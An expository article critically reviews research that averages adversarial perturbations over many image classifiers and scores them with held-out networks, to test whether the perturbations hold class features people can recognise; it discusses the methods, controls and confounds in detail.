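# Using held-out classifiers to test whether adversarial perturbations carry class information that people can recognise

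## Adversarial perturbations and the question of what they contain

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person, and the perturbation alone, when brightened enough to see, usually looks like noise. It could still contain traces of a recognisable object that are too faint or broken up to notice. Menn and Lee (2022) looked for such traces in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*. They turned perturbations into pictures, gave the pictures to classifiers that had not been used to compute the perturbations, and counted how often those classifiers predicted the class of the original image. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) applied the same test to larger photographs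 and more attack methods.

### Classifiers, perturbations and transfer

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values and puts out a list of probabilities, one for each class in its training data. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this in two steps. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $Z(x)$ into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

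$$F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x)), \qquad C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i .$$

The label $C(x)$ is the class with the largest probability. Three datasets recur in this work: MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes), CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes).

The arg max always returns a class. A classifier of this kind has no output for a picture that shows nothing, so it labels television static just as it labels a photograph of a dog.

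Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported that barely visible changes could make a network misclassify images it had classified correctly. In a well-known case, reproduced in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, but labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence once a faint perturbation is added. The altered image is an adversarial example, and the perturbation is the difference between it and the original. The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, very close to a real one, for which the network gives the wrong output.

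Finding such a change is a constrained optimisation problem. Write $x$ for the image, scaled so that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ for the perturbation. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq C(x), \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

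The condition on $x+\delta$ keeps the result a valid image. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change. The $L_2$ norm is Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. A change can be small in one norm and large in the other. Switching one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives 1 in both norms. Shifting every value of a 299 by 299 colour image by 0.02 gives an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.02 but an $L_2$ norm of about 10.4, because the image has 268,203 values. Many attacks instead fix a limit $\epsilon$ on $\|\delta\|_\infty$ and then increase the network's loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct class falls.

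These formulas don't directly measure what a person sees. They use the norm as a proxy for visibility, which Carlini and Wagner acknowledge is imperfect. The formulas also neither require $\delta$ to look like an object nor prevent it from doing so, so finding out what perturbations contain takes experiments.

The effect of an adversarial perturbation depends on its particular pattern as well as its size, and a pattern can carry information. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits. People could hardly read the noisy digits, but classification accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero on the networks they were made for.

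Some of that pattern is common to different networks. An adversarial example made on one network often misleads another, which is called transfer. When Szegedy and colleagues fed altered digits from one MNIST network to others, the second network's error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Between two networks with hidden layers, it was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other, while random noise with a larger standard deviation (0.1) caused no errors on either network. The researchers also found transfer between networks trained on disjoint halves of the MNIST training set, which suggests that the perturbations are not just quirks of one training run.

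Transfer experiments add the perturbation to the image and count a classifier's wrong predictions. Menn and Lee instead rescaled the perturbation alone into a picture and counted the predictions that matched the original class.

### Five ways of computing a perturbation

The experiments on recognisable content use five attacks. Three of them rely on the gradient of the network's output or loss, which measures how quickly the output or loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases.

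The Basic Iterative Method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, moves every pixel value a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss $J$ for the true class $y$, trims the result so that no value strays more than $\epsilon$ from the original, and repeats:

$$X_0 = X, \qquad X_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{X_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N, y))\big\} .$$

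The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimises the squared $L_2$ size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty that shrinks as the target class's logit overtakes all the others. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed DeepFool for the untargeted problem. It treats the network as if it were linear near the image, steps to the nearest boundary with another class, and repeats until the label changes.

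The other two attacks need no gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, search at random with square-shaped changes at random positions, guided only by the classifier's output scores. The One-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, uses an evolutionary search in which, as *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) explains, each candidate is a pixel position together with the change to make there. (Menn and colleagues let it change three pixels, despite the name.)

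### Two views of what a perturbation changes

There are still several competing explanations for why such small changes work. One, listed by Menn and colleagues, is that networks respond too linearly to their inputs, so many tiny changes add up. The test for recognisable content is most relevant to a different disagreement, about what kind of feature a perturbation alters.

On one view, which Menn and colleagues trace to Ilyas and others, training adjusts a network only to reduce its loss, so the network may learn any pattern that predicts the class, including patterns that mean nothing to people. Researchers call such patterns non-robust features when a small perturbation can reverse them. On this account, an adversarial perturbation changes these features, and it looks like noise to people because they do not see them. The main evidence for this view comes from experiments that train networks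 on deliberately mislabelled images.

Menn and colleagues take the other view, that adversarial perturbations probably contain features people can recognise. They argue that people label the training images by such features, for example the tyre of a car, the crest of a cock or the outline of an animal, so a well-trained network should rely on them at least in part. A perturbation that misleads the network will probably alter the features the network relies on, including the recognisable ones.

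There are two proposed explanations for why hardly anybody sees recognisable class information in adversarial perturbations. The first is that the gradients of neural networks are noisy, so perturbations computed from them are noisy too. The second is that each network has learned only some of the useful features in its data, so a perturbation made on that network changes only those features and shows an incomplete object. If both are right, combining the perturbations that many different networks produce for one image should cancel noise and fill in missing parts. Menn and Lee's averaging method is based on this idea.

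For untargeted attacks, Menn and colleagues expect the perturbation to contain something like a photographic negative of the object already in the image. Adding this negative to the image weakens the object, which they call the masking effect. This is why the test counts the original image's class as the right answer. Targeted attacks more often show a generation effect, in which the perturbation adds features of another class, such as a larger, redder crest on a hen when the target class is "cock".

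The weak point of the argument is the phrase "at least in part". If a network uses both recognisable and invisible features, an attack that looks for the smallest change that works might alter only the invisible ones. The argument therefore makes hidden objects plausible but does not show that they are there. Transfer does not show this either. Menn and colleagues explain transfer by supposing that different networks rely on overlapping recognisable features, so that damage to those features harms them all. But networks that had learned overlapping invisible patterns would share errors for the same reason.

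The two views are also partly compatible, since one perturbation could alter both kinds of feature, but they lead to different predictions about what remains once the noise is removed. If perturbations work only through patterns that people cannot see, removing the noise should reveal nothing a person would recognise.

### Where the test came from

Menn and Lee, both then at National Taiwan University, used MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the 2022 paper, which they revised in 2023. They divided their networks into source models, which they used to compute perturbations, and "testing models", which they used only to evaluate the results. A testing model is a held-out classifier, meaning a trained network that takes no part in computing the perturbation. They made the strong claim that recognisable information in the perturbation is "the key conspirator" behind the network's error.

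The September 2023 paper, with Tzu-hsun Feng and Sriram Vishwanath as additional authors, added ImageNet and the two gradient-free attacks. It also claimed less about causes. Recognisable features are still important in its account, but Menn and colleagues say that their findings "do not rule out other factors" that could make perturbations effective. This weaker claim fits the test better, because when a held-out classifier labels a perturbation of a shark photograph "shark", the result is evidence about what the perturbation contains, but not about how much of the original error came from the shark shape rather than the rest of the perturbation.

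In their 2023 paper, Menn and colleagues asked people to label pictures for one condition, BIM perturbations averaged over many networks. They split 200 pictures into four sets and had twelve people label each set, for a total of 2,400 judgements. They had six conditions to assess, because they tested three gradient-based attacks, each with both averaged perturbations and ordinary ones from a single source model. Human testing of all six at the same rate would have taken 14,400 judgements. Menn and colleagues say they lacked the resources for this, so they substituted the score of VGG-16, a standard image classifier that they had kept out of the source models, for human answers. This practical reason for using the classifier doesn't show whether its score is a good substitute.

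### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The perturbation contains recognisable features" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the perturbation carries class information. This means only that the perturbation and the original image's class are statistically dependent, so some procedure, perhaps a very elaborate one, could guess the class better with the perturbation than without it. This is very likely true, since an untargeted attack such as BIM computes the perturbation from the image and its correct label. But the information might be in fine texture that no person or existing classifier could use without special training.

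A further claim is that a classifier can recognise this information, meaning that a network trained on ordinary photographs assigns the rescaled perturbation to the right class. The recognisability score is the share of rescaled perturbations that the network classifies correctly. The claim that people can recognise the information concerns human recognisability, which is the share of the same rescaled perturbations that people assign to the right class.

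A high recognisability score supports the claim that perturbations carry class information, provided the classes are balanced. With equal numbers of pictures from $k$ classes, any rule that ignores the pictures is right $1/k$ of the time on average, which is 10% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 5% for the twenty ImageNet classes that Menn and colleagues chose. A score well above that means the answers depend on something in the pictures.

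There is no such protection within a single class, as Menn and Lee found. Their averaged perturbations of CIFAR-10 cats were hard for people to make out, yet the held-out classifiers labelled them "cat". Menn and Lee then gave four held-out classifiers 100 images of random noise, matched to the dataset's mean and variance. One classifier labelled all of them cats, two labelled 95% and 77% of them cats and the rest birds, and the fourth labelled all of them birds. They suggest that the networks use cat or bird as a default for anything that does not resemble the other eight classes. Whatever the cause, a classifier that labels noise as "cat" would label the cat perturbations correctly even if they contained no cat features.

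The cat result shows that a classifier's answer can differ from a person's, which matters most for the disagreement about features. Someone who thinks perturbations work through patterns invisible to people can still accept that they carry class information and that classifiers read it, since on this view networks are sensitive to exactly those patterns. They disagree with Menn and colleagues only about whether people can recognise that information, and a classifier's score is evidence on that question only to the extent that the classifier recognises what a person would.

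## Averaging perturbations over many networks

Menn and Lee average the perturbations that many networks produce for the same photograph. Unrelated noise largely cancels, and the average can combine features from different networks, such as a fin from one and a tail from another.

### How the averaged perturbations are made

The number of trained networks available for download is limited, so Menn and Lee borrowed a trick from research on explaining classifiers. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, worked with sensitivity maps, which show how strongly a network's class score responds to each pixel. They added different random noise to several copies of an image, computed a map for each copy and averaged the maps. Menn and Lee did the same with perturbations:

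$$V(x) = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} V_i\big(x + N_{ij}\big), \qquad N_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $V_i$ is the perturbation that an attack computes on source model $i$, $m$ is the number of source models, $n$ is the number of noisy copies per model, and $N_{ij}$ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

The ImageNet experiment used the first ten validation images from each of 20 classes, 200 in total. Of the 274 trained networks downloaded from a public collection, four were set aside as held-out classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and BN-Inception. The other 270 served as source models. With ten noisy copies per model, each image needed 2,700 perturbations, or 540,000 runs of each attack over the whole set. The single-model perturbations used for comparison came from ResNet-50, which was also one of the held-out classifiers.

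According to Menn's (2023) master's thesis, *Discovering and Analyzing Human-Recognizable Information Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, the standard version of DeepFool would have taken about three years on one graphics card, so he made it consider only the ten highest-scoring classes instead of all 1,000. The smaller datasets allowed more copies per network. Most CIFAR-10 attacks used 66 source models with 100 copies each, and the MNIST attacks used 100 source models with 20 copies each.

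The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 for BIM and 0.05 for CW and DeepFool, on pixel values between 0 and 1. Menn found that stronger noise gives clearer pictures but also changes the perturbations more, so he looked for the smallest amount that still worked well. He also raised two settings of the CW attack above their usual values to make the recognisable content easier to see. (The 2022 paper lists the usual values and reports identical attack results, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.) Tuning like this is reasonable when looking for hidden content, but it means the clearest pictures don't reliably show how visible that content is in ordinary perturbations.

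Adding noise to the image creates a further problem. It changes the network's scores before the attack begins. DeepFool cannot start if the noise alone has already made the network misclassify the image, and an attack that aims for the runner-up class may pick a different one. Menn and Lee therefore corrected the outputs. If $f$ gives the network's class scores, the attack sees

$$f'(x+N+\delta) = f(x+N+\delta) + \big[f(x) - f(x+N)\big].$$

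When $\delta = 0$, this equals $f(x)$, so every attack starts from the scores of the clean image. The term in brackets stays constant during the attack, so it shifts the scores without affecting how they change with $\delta$.

### How much noise the average removes

At any one pixel, each of $N$ perturbations can be modelled as $S + e_k$, where $S$ is common to all of them and $e_k$ is noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$. If the noise terms are independent, their mean has variance $s^2/N$, so averaging reduces the typical size of the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$ and leaves $S$ unchanged. Averaging 2,700 perturbations improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{2700} \approx 52$. A common pattern one tenth as strong as the noise in a single perturbation would then be about five times as strong as the remaining noise.

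Menn and colleagues say only that the noise from different networks is "likely independent", and small departures from independence matter a lot. If every pair of noise terms has correlation $r$, the variance of their mean is

$$s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right].$$

If $r = 0.01$, a value chosen only for illustration, averaging 2,700 perturbations leaves about 0.0104 of the original variance, and the improvement drops from 52 to about 10. More networks would hardly help, because the improvement cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{r} = 10$.

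The noise terms from ten noisy copies passed through one network are also unlikely to be as independent as those from ten different networks. If, again as an illustration, the noise terms had a correlation of 0.5 within a network and zero between networks, the improvement would be a factor of about 22.

There is some evidence that different networks' noise is close to independent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that gradients from many networks conflicted when averaged directly, and their average shrank towards zero. They conjecture that the gradients of normally trained networks point in largely random directions. This shrinkage stalls an attack that needs the averaged gradient for its next step, but it does much less harm to Menn and Lee's method, which averages finished perturbations and then rescales the result.

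But some patterns that look like noise survive averaging. When Menn averaged perturbations over 1,000 noisy copies of an image on a single network, a regular grid appeared. The grid repeated every pixel when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and about every 30 pixels when it was 0.5. He attributes the grid to convolution, which these networks use to scan an image and which uses some pixels more often than others. If many networks produce a similar grid, averaging over them will keep it.

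So $S$ is whatever the perturbations have in common. It could include the outline of a shark, a grid caused by how the networks are built, or a pattern that predicts "shark" but means nothing to a person, and averaging does not separate these.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the usual explanation of SmoothGrad, which is that averaging over noisy copies cancels the noise and keeps the main signal. However, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports a finding by Seo and others that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the network's prediction function. If that finding is right, averaging may do more than remove noise from an existing picture.

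Menn and colleagues ran a control that avoids this worry, averaging 270 perturbations, one from each source model, without added noise. The recognisable shapes were still there, so the added noise does not create them. They were fainter without it, as expected, because the best possible improvement falls from 52 to $\sqrt{270} \approx 16$.

### Masking and generation

In untargeted attacks, the averaged perturbations mostly show the masking effect. The single-model perturbation of a great white shark looks like noise, while the averaged one, with its sign reversed, shows the shark's outline. Menn and colleagues explain why a negative of the object would mislead a network. For a small perturbation, the score of the correct class changes by approximately

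$$s_y(x+\delta) - s_y(x) \approx \nabla s_y(x) \cdot \delta .$$

The gradient $\nabla s_y(x)$ is large where the network relies on the image. Subtracting a little of the object there makes the right-hand side negative, so the score falls.

The negative does not always cover the whole object. For a dog in CIFAR-10, the averaged perturbation mainly shows the face. For one daisy, Menn found that the CW perturbation was weak on the petals and strong on the background around them, the reverse of the usual pattern. He suggests that brightening the background can have much the same effect as darkening the object.

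In one example of the generation effect, a targeted attack tries to turn a Siamese cat into a tiger, and the averaged perturbation makes the fur orange, strengthens the stripes and changes the eyes from blue to orange. The hen that grows a cock's crest also gains a green patch below the head and more colourful feathers. In an example from Menn's thesis, a curled-up slug acquires a spiral pattern, like a shell, when the target is "snail". These pictures exaggerate the changes because the researchers enlarged each perturbation until its highest value was 0.5, half the full brightness range, before adding it to the photograph.

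Generated features are harder to see than masked ones, partly because of averaging. The object in the photograph fixes where a masking pattern must go, so different networks tend to produce similar ones. Nothing in a photograph of a car fixes where a snake's features should go. One network may add scales to the door and another a curve along the roof, and each feature fades when averaged with perturbations that lack it. If ten of the 270 networks produced the same feature in the same place, it would keep only about 4% of its strength. Turning a hen into a cock requires a particular change, so the networks produce more similar perturbations.

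Menn and colleagues chose closely related pairs of classes for this reason, and Menn says the generation effect does not appear in every image. The tiger and cock examples therefore show that generated features can be recognisable, but not how often they are.

Other methods reveal target features without averaging separate perturbations from many networks. Jalwana and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, repeatedly accumulated perturbations on a single network until visible features of the target class emerged. Liu and colleagues computed one perturbation against many networks at once, and it looked more like the target class as they added networks. A joint attack optimises a single change to work on all the networks, so it can produce one consistent depiction of the target instead of an average of many incompatible ones. Both results suggest that networks respond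 to visible features of the target class, but they are weaker evidence about what ordinary attacks produce because both methods are unusual.

### Attacks that use no gradients

Menn and colleagues tested two attacks that don't use gradients, Square Attack and the One-pixel attack, which should behave differently if noisy gradients are the only source of the effect. They added no noise here either, because both attacks already involve random choices.

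Square Attack normally starts from a striped pattern. They started it from a blank pattern instead, so the stripes could not affect the result, and ran the attack 100 times on each network. Each averaged picture combined about 27,000 perturbations and took about five hours to compute, which limited them to 40 images. The One-pixel attack took about 80 hours per picture, even with only ten runs per network, and they tested it on ten images.

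Masking appeared with both attacks, so the shapes cannot be a by-product of gradient calculations. But the effect was uneven. In the averaged Square Attack perturbations shown in Menn's thesis, a tree frog's outline is unclear, and only the head and fin of a shark are clearly visible. He suggests that square patches trace complicated edges poorly, so these objects would need many more perturbations.

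### Similarity between attacks

If different attacks mask the same object, their averaged perturbations should resemble each other. Menn and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated:

$$\cos(V_a, V_b) = \frac{V_a \cdot V_b}{\|V_a\|_2\,\|V_b\|_2}.$$

Inside the object's outline, single-model perturbations of the same image from different attacks had an average similarity of 0.13 to 0.31, depending on the pair of attacks. The range was 0.40 to 0.58 after averaging over 270 networks without added noise, and 0.43 to 0.64 after averaging all 2,700 perturbations.

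The rise in similarity supports the idea that the attacks share a part that noise normally hides. It does not show whether people can recognise that part, because averaging would raise the similarity either way.

The last tenfold increase in the number of perturbations barely changed the similarities, though it should have reduced the noise by a further factor of about three if the noise were independent. Either averaging had already removed most of the noise it could, or the extra perturbations mostly repeated noise that was already in the average. In the first case, the remaining differences must come largely from the attacks themselves. Menn points out that some attacks limit the size of the perturbation as they compute it and others don't.

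### Does averaging add anything?

Menn and colleagues argue that averaging does not introduce any new information, and their evidence is that averaged perturbations still mislead networks. To compare attack strength fairly, they kept only the sign of each perturbation value and gave every value the same size:

$$V' = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(V), \qquad \epsilon = 0.02 .$$

They added $V'$ to the 200 images and measured how many the held-out classifiers got right. Without perturbation, the four classifiers averaged 81.8% accuracy. Random changes of plus or minus 0.02 at every pixel made almost no difference.

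| Attack | ResNet-50, single-model | ResNet-50, averaged | Other three, single-model | Other three, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.0% | 13.0% | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| CW | 7.0% | 18.5% | 77.0% | 19.7% |
| DeepFool | 4.5% | 14.0% | 68.3% | 15.2% |

BIM lowers accuracy from 81.8% to 63.3% with single-model perturbations and to 13.2% with averaged ones. The last two figures exclude ResNet-50 because the single-model perturbations came from that network. The order reverses on ResNet-50, where single-model perturbations lower accuracy to zero and averaged ones lower it to 13.0%.

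These results make sense if each perturbation has a network-specific part, which works mainly on the network it came from, and a shared part, which also works on others. Averaging removes most of the network-specific part, leaving the shared part relatively stronger. Menn's thesis accepts that a perturbation can fool its own network just by matching the noise in that network's gradient, with no recognisable content.

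Averaging "adds nothing" only relative to the full set of 2,700 perturbations from which the average is calculated. Compared with a single perturbation, the average adds evidence from 269 other networks. The large change in attack strength also suggests that the average is a different kind of object from the perturbation ResNet-50 produced.

Continued attack strength is also weak evidence that the shared part is recognisable. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations computed jointly against more networks transfer better in both untargeted and targeted attacks. Shared non-robust features would explain this as well as recognisable features would. The perturbation in this test differs slightly from the picture in which people see a shark, because taking the sign gives a faint background pixel the same strength as a pixel on the shark's fin.

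### From the average to a single perturbation

Suppose that the averaged perturbation of the shark really does look like a shark. There is a good argument that the individual perturbations must then have something to do with sharks too. Let $O$ be the reversed image of the shark, and measure how well a perturbation matches it by the product $V_k \cdot O$. Because averaging is linear,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} V_k \cdot O = V \cdot O .$$

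If the average matches the shark, the individual perturbations match it too, on average. The shape cannot come from nowhere.

But a perturbation can match a shark slightly without containing a recognisable one, as the One-pixel attack shows. The attack may change only three pixels, which cannot form the outline of a shark, a barn or a frog, even after careful cleaning up. Yet the average of 2,700 such perturbations shows masking, because the attack tends to choose pixels on the object. The average maps where the attacks change pixels, so it shows an object that no single perturbation contains.

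BIM perturbations cover the whole image, so each one could contain a faint but complete object, a few fragments, or just a slight tendency to darken the right places. All three would give the same average. The attack results narrow these possibilities slightly. Single-model BIM perturbations reduced the other networks' accuracy to 63.3%, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so at least some of them contain a pattern that affects more than one network. The cosine similarity between perturbations that one attack computes on different networks would measure more directly how much of a typical perturbation is shared across networks, but not whether a person could recognise the shared part.

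MNIST may be an exception, where the claim about single perturbations doesn't need averaging. Menn and colleagues report that even single-model perturbations of handwritten digits show recognisable features, most clearly with the CW attack. But Menn's thesis from three months earlier describes the single-model perturbations in all three datasets as full of noise, with recognisable content hard to see.

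## Turning a perturbation into a picture and scoring it

A raw BIM perturbation of an ImageNet photograph would be an almost uniformly black image to a network. Its values are all within 0.02 of zero, on a scale where photographs run from 0 to 1, and many are negative, whereas a photograph has no negative values. Menn and colleagues therefore give the perturbation the brightness and contrast of an ordinary photograph before they run a held-out classifier on it.

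### The procedure

Let $V_i$ be the perturbation of image $i$, and let $y_i$ be that image's label. Let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of pixel values in the dataset, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be the list of candidate classes, which has 20 entries for ImageNet. The scoring runs as follows.

1. Invert the perturbation: $A_i = -V_i$.
2. Match its mean and standard deviation to the dataset: $B_i = m + s\,\dfrac{A_i - \mathrm{mean}(A_i)}{\mathrm{sd}(A_i)}$.
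3. Halve the result: $P_i = 0.5\,B_i$.
4. Run the held-out classifier on $P_i$ to get an output $Z_c(P_i)$ for every class $c$.
5. Take the candidate class with the highest output: $\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} Z_c(P_i)$.
6. Count the matches with the original labels.

The recognisability score is the share of matches among the $n$ pictures:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = y_i\big].$$

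Suppose the averaged perturbation darkens a pixel on a white daisy petal by 0.006, and the whole perturbation has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The dataset's mean and standard deviation are 0.45 and 0.22, rounded figures close to ImageNet's. Inversion changes the pixel's value to 0.006 and the perturbation's mean to −0.001. The pixel is now 0.007 above the mean, or 1.75 standard deviations, so matching sets it to 0.45 + 1.75 × 0.22 = 0.835, a light grey. Halving lowers it to about 0.42. A pixel at the perturbation's mean goes to 0.45 and then to 0.225.

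### Inverting and rescaling

The inversion undoes the masking effect by turning the negative of the object into a positive, which is closer to the photographs the classifier was trained on. Menn and colleagues apply the same rule to every image without using the label, so this step cannot leak the label into the picture.

This procedure favours one kind of content, because anything the attack added to the image comes out as a negative. On MNIST, the averaged BIM perturbation of a "1" contained a blurred "4", and the averaged CW perturbation contained a clear "7". A classifier that labelled the CW picture "7" would be marked wrong despite the visible 7.

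Matching the mean and standard deviation makes the faint pattern visible and, according to Menn and colleagues, corrects a colour distortion that averaging leaves behind. It also discards all information about the perturbation's strength, because multiplying a perturbation by any positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves $B_i$ unchanged. A perturbation too weak to mislead any network would therefore get the same score as a scaled-up copy that misleads them all.

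Matching preserves the ratio of pattern to noise, because the two share a fixed amount of contrast. If a pattern is one tenth as strong as the noise around it, then after matching the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.219 and the pattern about 0.022. If averaging makes the pattern five times as strong as the noise, the matched values are 0.216 for the pattern and 0.043 for the noise.

VGG-16 often fails to recognise a faint object under noise. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) reduced photographs to 30% contrast and added random noise. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 44.0% when the noise reached plus or minus 0.1, a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is roughly that of the faded photographs. At plus or minus 0.35, its accuracy was at chance. If a single-model perturbation contained a complete but faint shark under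 noise ten times as strong, VGG-16 would probably miss it, so a chance-level score cannot show that the shark is absent.

Matching can also push values outside the range from 0 to 1. If a perturbation's values followed a bell curve, just under 3% would fall outside this range with the ImageNet figures above. MNIST images are mostly black, with a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so about a third of the values would be negative under the same assumption. A screen shows negative values as black, but a classifier receives them unchanged, so a person and a classifier can receive slightly different versions of the same picture.

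### The factor of 0.5

Menn and Lee say they halved the contrast because this raised the classifier's accuracy. The later paper adds that halving reduces the effect of domain shift, the difference between these pictures and the photographs VGG-16 was trained on. One possible explanation is that perturbations vary more from pixel to pixel than photographs do. At equal overall contrast, they would then contain far more fine texture than the training photographs, and halving the contrast would bring that texture closer to the usual amount.

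Choosing a setting because it raises the score biases the result upwards if the same pictures are used for both the choice and the score. The bias is probably small here. With 200 pictures and a score near 56%, sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points. If Menn and Lee had tried ten equally good factors with independent errors, the best score would have exceeded the true value by about 5 points on average. Because all ten scores would come from the same pictures, their errors would not be independent and the bias would be smaller than that, so it could not raise a score from 5% to 56%.

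The dependence on the factor matters more. The 56% score comes from a setting that suits VGG-16, and the score at full contrast might be a good deal lower. The factor could also suit one attack better than another and so distort comparisons. Researchers can easily address these problems by choosing the factor on separate images and then keeping it fixed, or by plotting the score over a range of factors, with every control run at the same settings.

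The halving also dims the picture, which may not be intended. Geirhos and colleagues reduced contrast with a formula that keeps mid-grey where it is. For a contrast of one half it is

$$\text{new value} = 0.5 \times \text{old value} + 0.25 .$$

The petal pixel at 0.835 would go to about 0.67 under this rule, but plain multiplication takes it to 0.42. Classifiers usually subtract the dataset's mean and divide by its standard deviation before they process an image. On that scale, plain multiplication makes the picture's average pixel about one standard deviation darker than a photograph's. If the factor is applied after the subtraction rather than before it, the contrast halves and the brightness stays the same. Anyone repeating the test has to choose between these orders, because they give the classifier quite different images.

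The file format can affect a classifier's score. In their contrast experiment, Geirhos and colleagues found that VGG-16 scored 8.8 points higher on average when they saved the images as lossless PNGs instead of JPEGs.

### The list of candidates

VGG-16 has an output for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but Menn and colleagues looked only at the outputs for the 20 classes from which they drew their images, to match the human test, in which people picked from the same 20 labels. Geirhos and colleagues also compared people and networks this way, using 16 broad categories.

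Restricting the comparison to 20 candidate classes makes the test easier. If the correct class is "great white shark", the picture counts as a hit when that class scores highest among the 20, even though VGG-16's output for "doormat", which is not a candidate, could be far higher. Chance performance also rises from 0.1% to 5%. A score over all 1,000 classes would also be useful, since a hit there means the classifier's top label was correct.

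The score also depends on which 20 classes are on the list. This list includes a shark, a tree frog, a snake, a panda, a pizza and a teapot, which differ greatly in outline and colour. An ambulance, a cab and a trolleybus are among the few similar classes. If the list also included ImageNet's other sharks, such as the tiger shark and the hammerhead, the same rough shark outline might count as a miss instead of a hit. CIFAR-10 and MNIST don't have this problem, because all ten of their classes are candidates.

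### Scoring a targeted attack

Neither paper reports a score for targeted attacks. Pictures like the one of the tiger-like cat would not work in this test because a classifier could label them from the underlying photograph alone.

A targeted score would need the perturbation on its own. The researcher would leave its sign as it is, since the added features are already positive, match the mean and standard deviation as before, and count how often the held-out classifier picks the target class $t_i$:

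$$R_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = t_i\big].$$

If the target class resembles the original, as with hen and cock, a bird-shaped remnant of the hen could lead a classifier to answer "cock" without any new cock features. Suppose instead that each target were chosen at random from the other 19 classes. A classifier that responded only to the original photograph would then be right at most one time in 19 (5.3%) on average, because its answer would not depend on the target. Accuracy clearly above that would have to come from what the attack added.

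Averaged perturbations would probably get a low score of this kind, because different networks add features in different places and averaging fades them. A low score would then show that the networks place the target's features differently, not that single perturbations lack those features.

### The scores

For untargeted attacks, the scores from Menn and colleagues are as follows.

| Dataset | Held-out classifiers | Chance | Perturbation | BIM | CW | DeepFool |
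|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 5% | single-model | 5.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 5% | averaged | 56.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | mean of four networks | 10% | single-model | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | mean of four networks | 10% | averaged | 63% | 46% | 21% |
| MNIST | one network | 10% | single-model | 18% | 46% | 17% |
| MNIST | one network | 10% | averaged | 57% | 44% | 68% |

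On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, single-model perturbations score no better than chance, but averaged ones score well above it. People did even better on the averaged BIM pictures, scoring 80.7%. On MNIST, even single-model perturbations beat chance. Averaging makes no visible difference for CW on MNIST, because the single-model perturbations already show clear shapes and have little noise to remove.

Differences between attacks are harder to interpret. DeepFool has the lowest score on CIFAR-10 and the highest on MNIST, but the gap on CIFAR-10 may be due more to the settings than to DeepFool itself. On that dataset, Menn and colleagues used 20 noisy copies per network for DeepFool and 100 for BIM and CW, so DeepFool's score of 21% comes from 1,320 perturbations per image and the others' scores from 6,600. They also used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 for DeepFool and 0.05 for the others.

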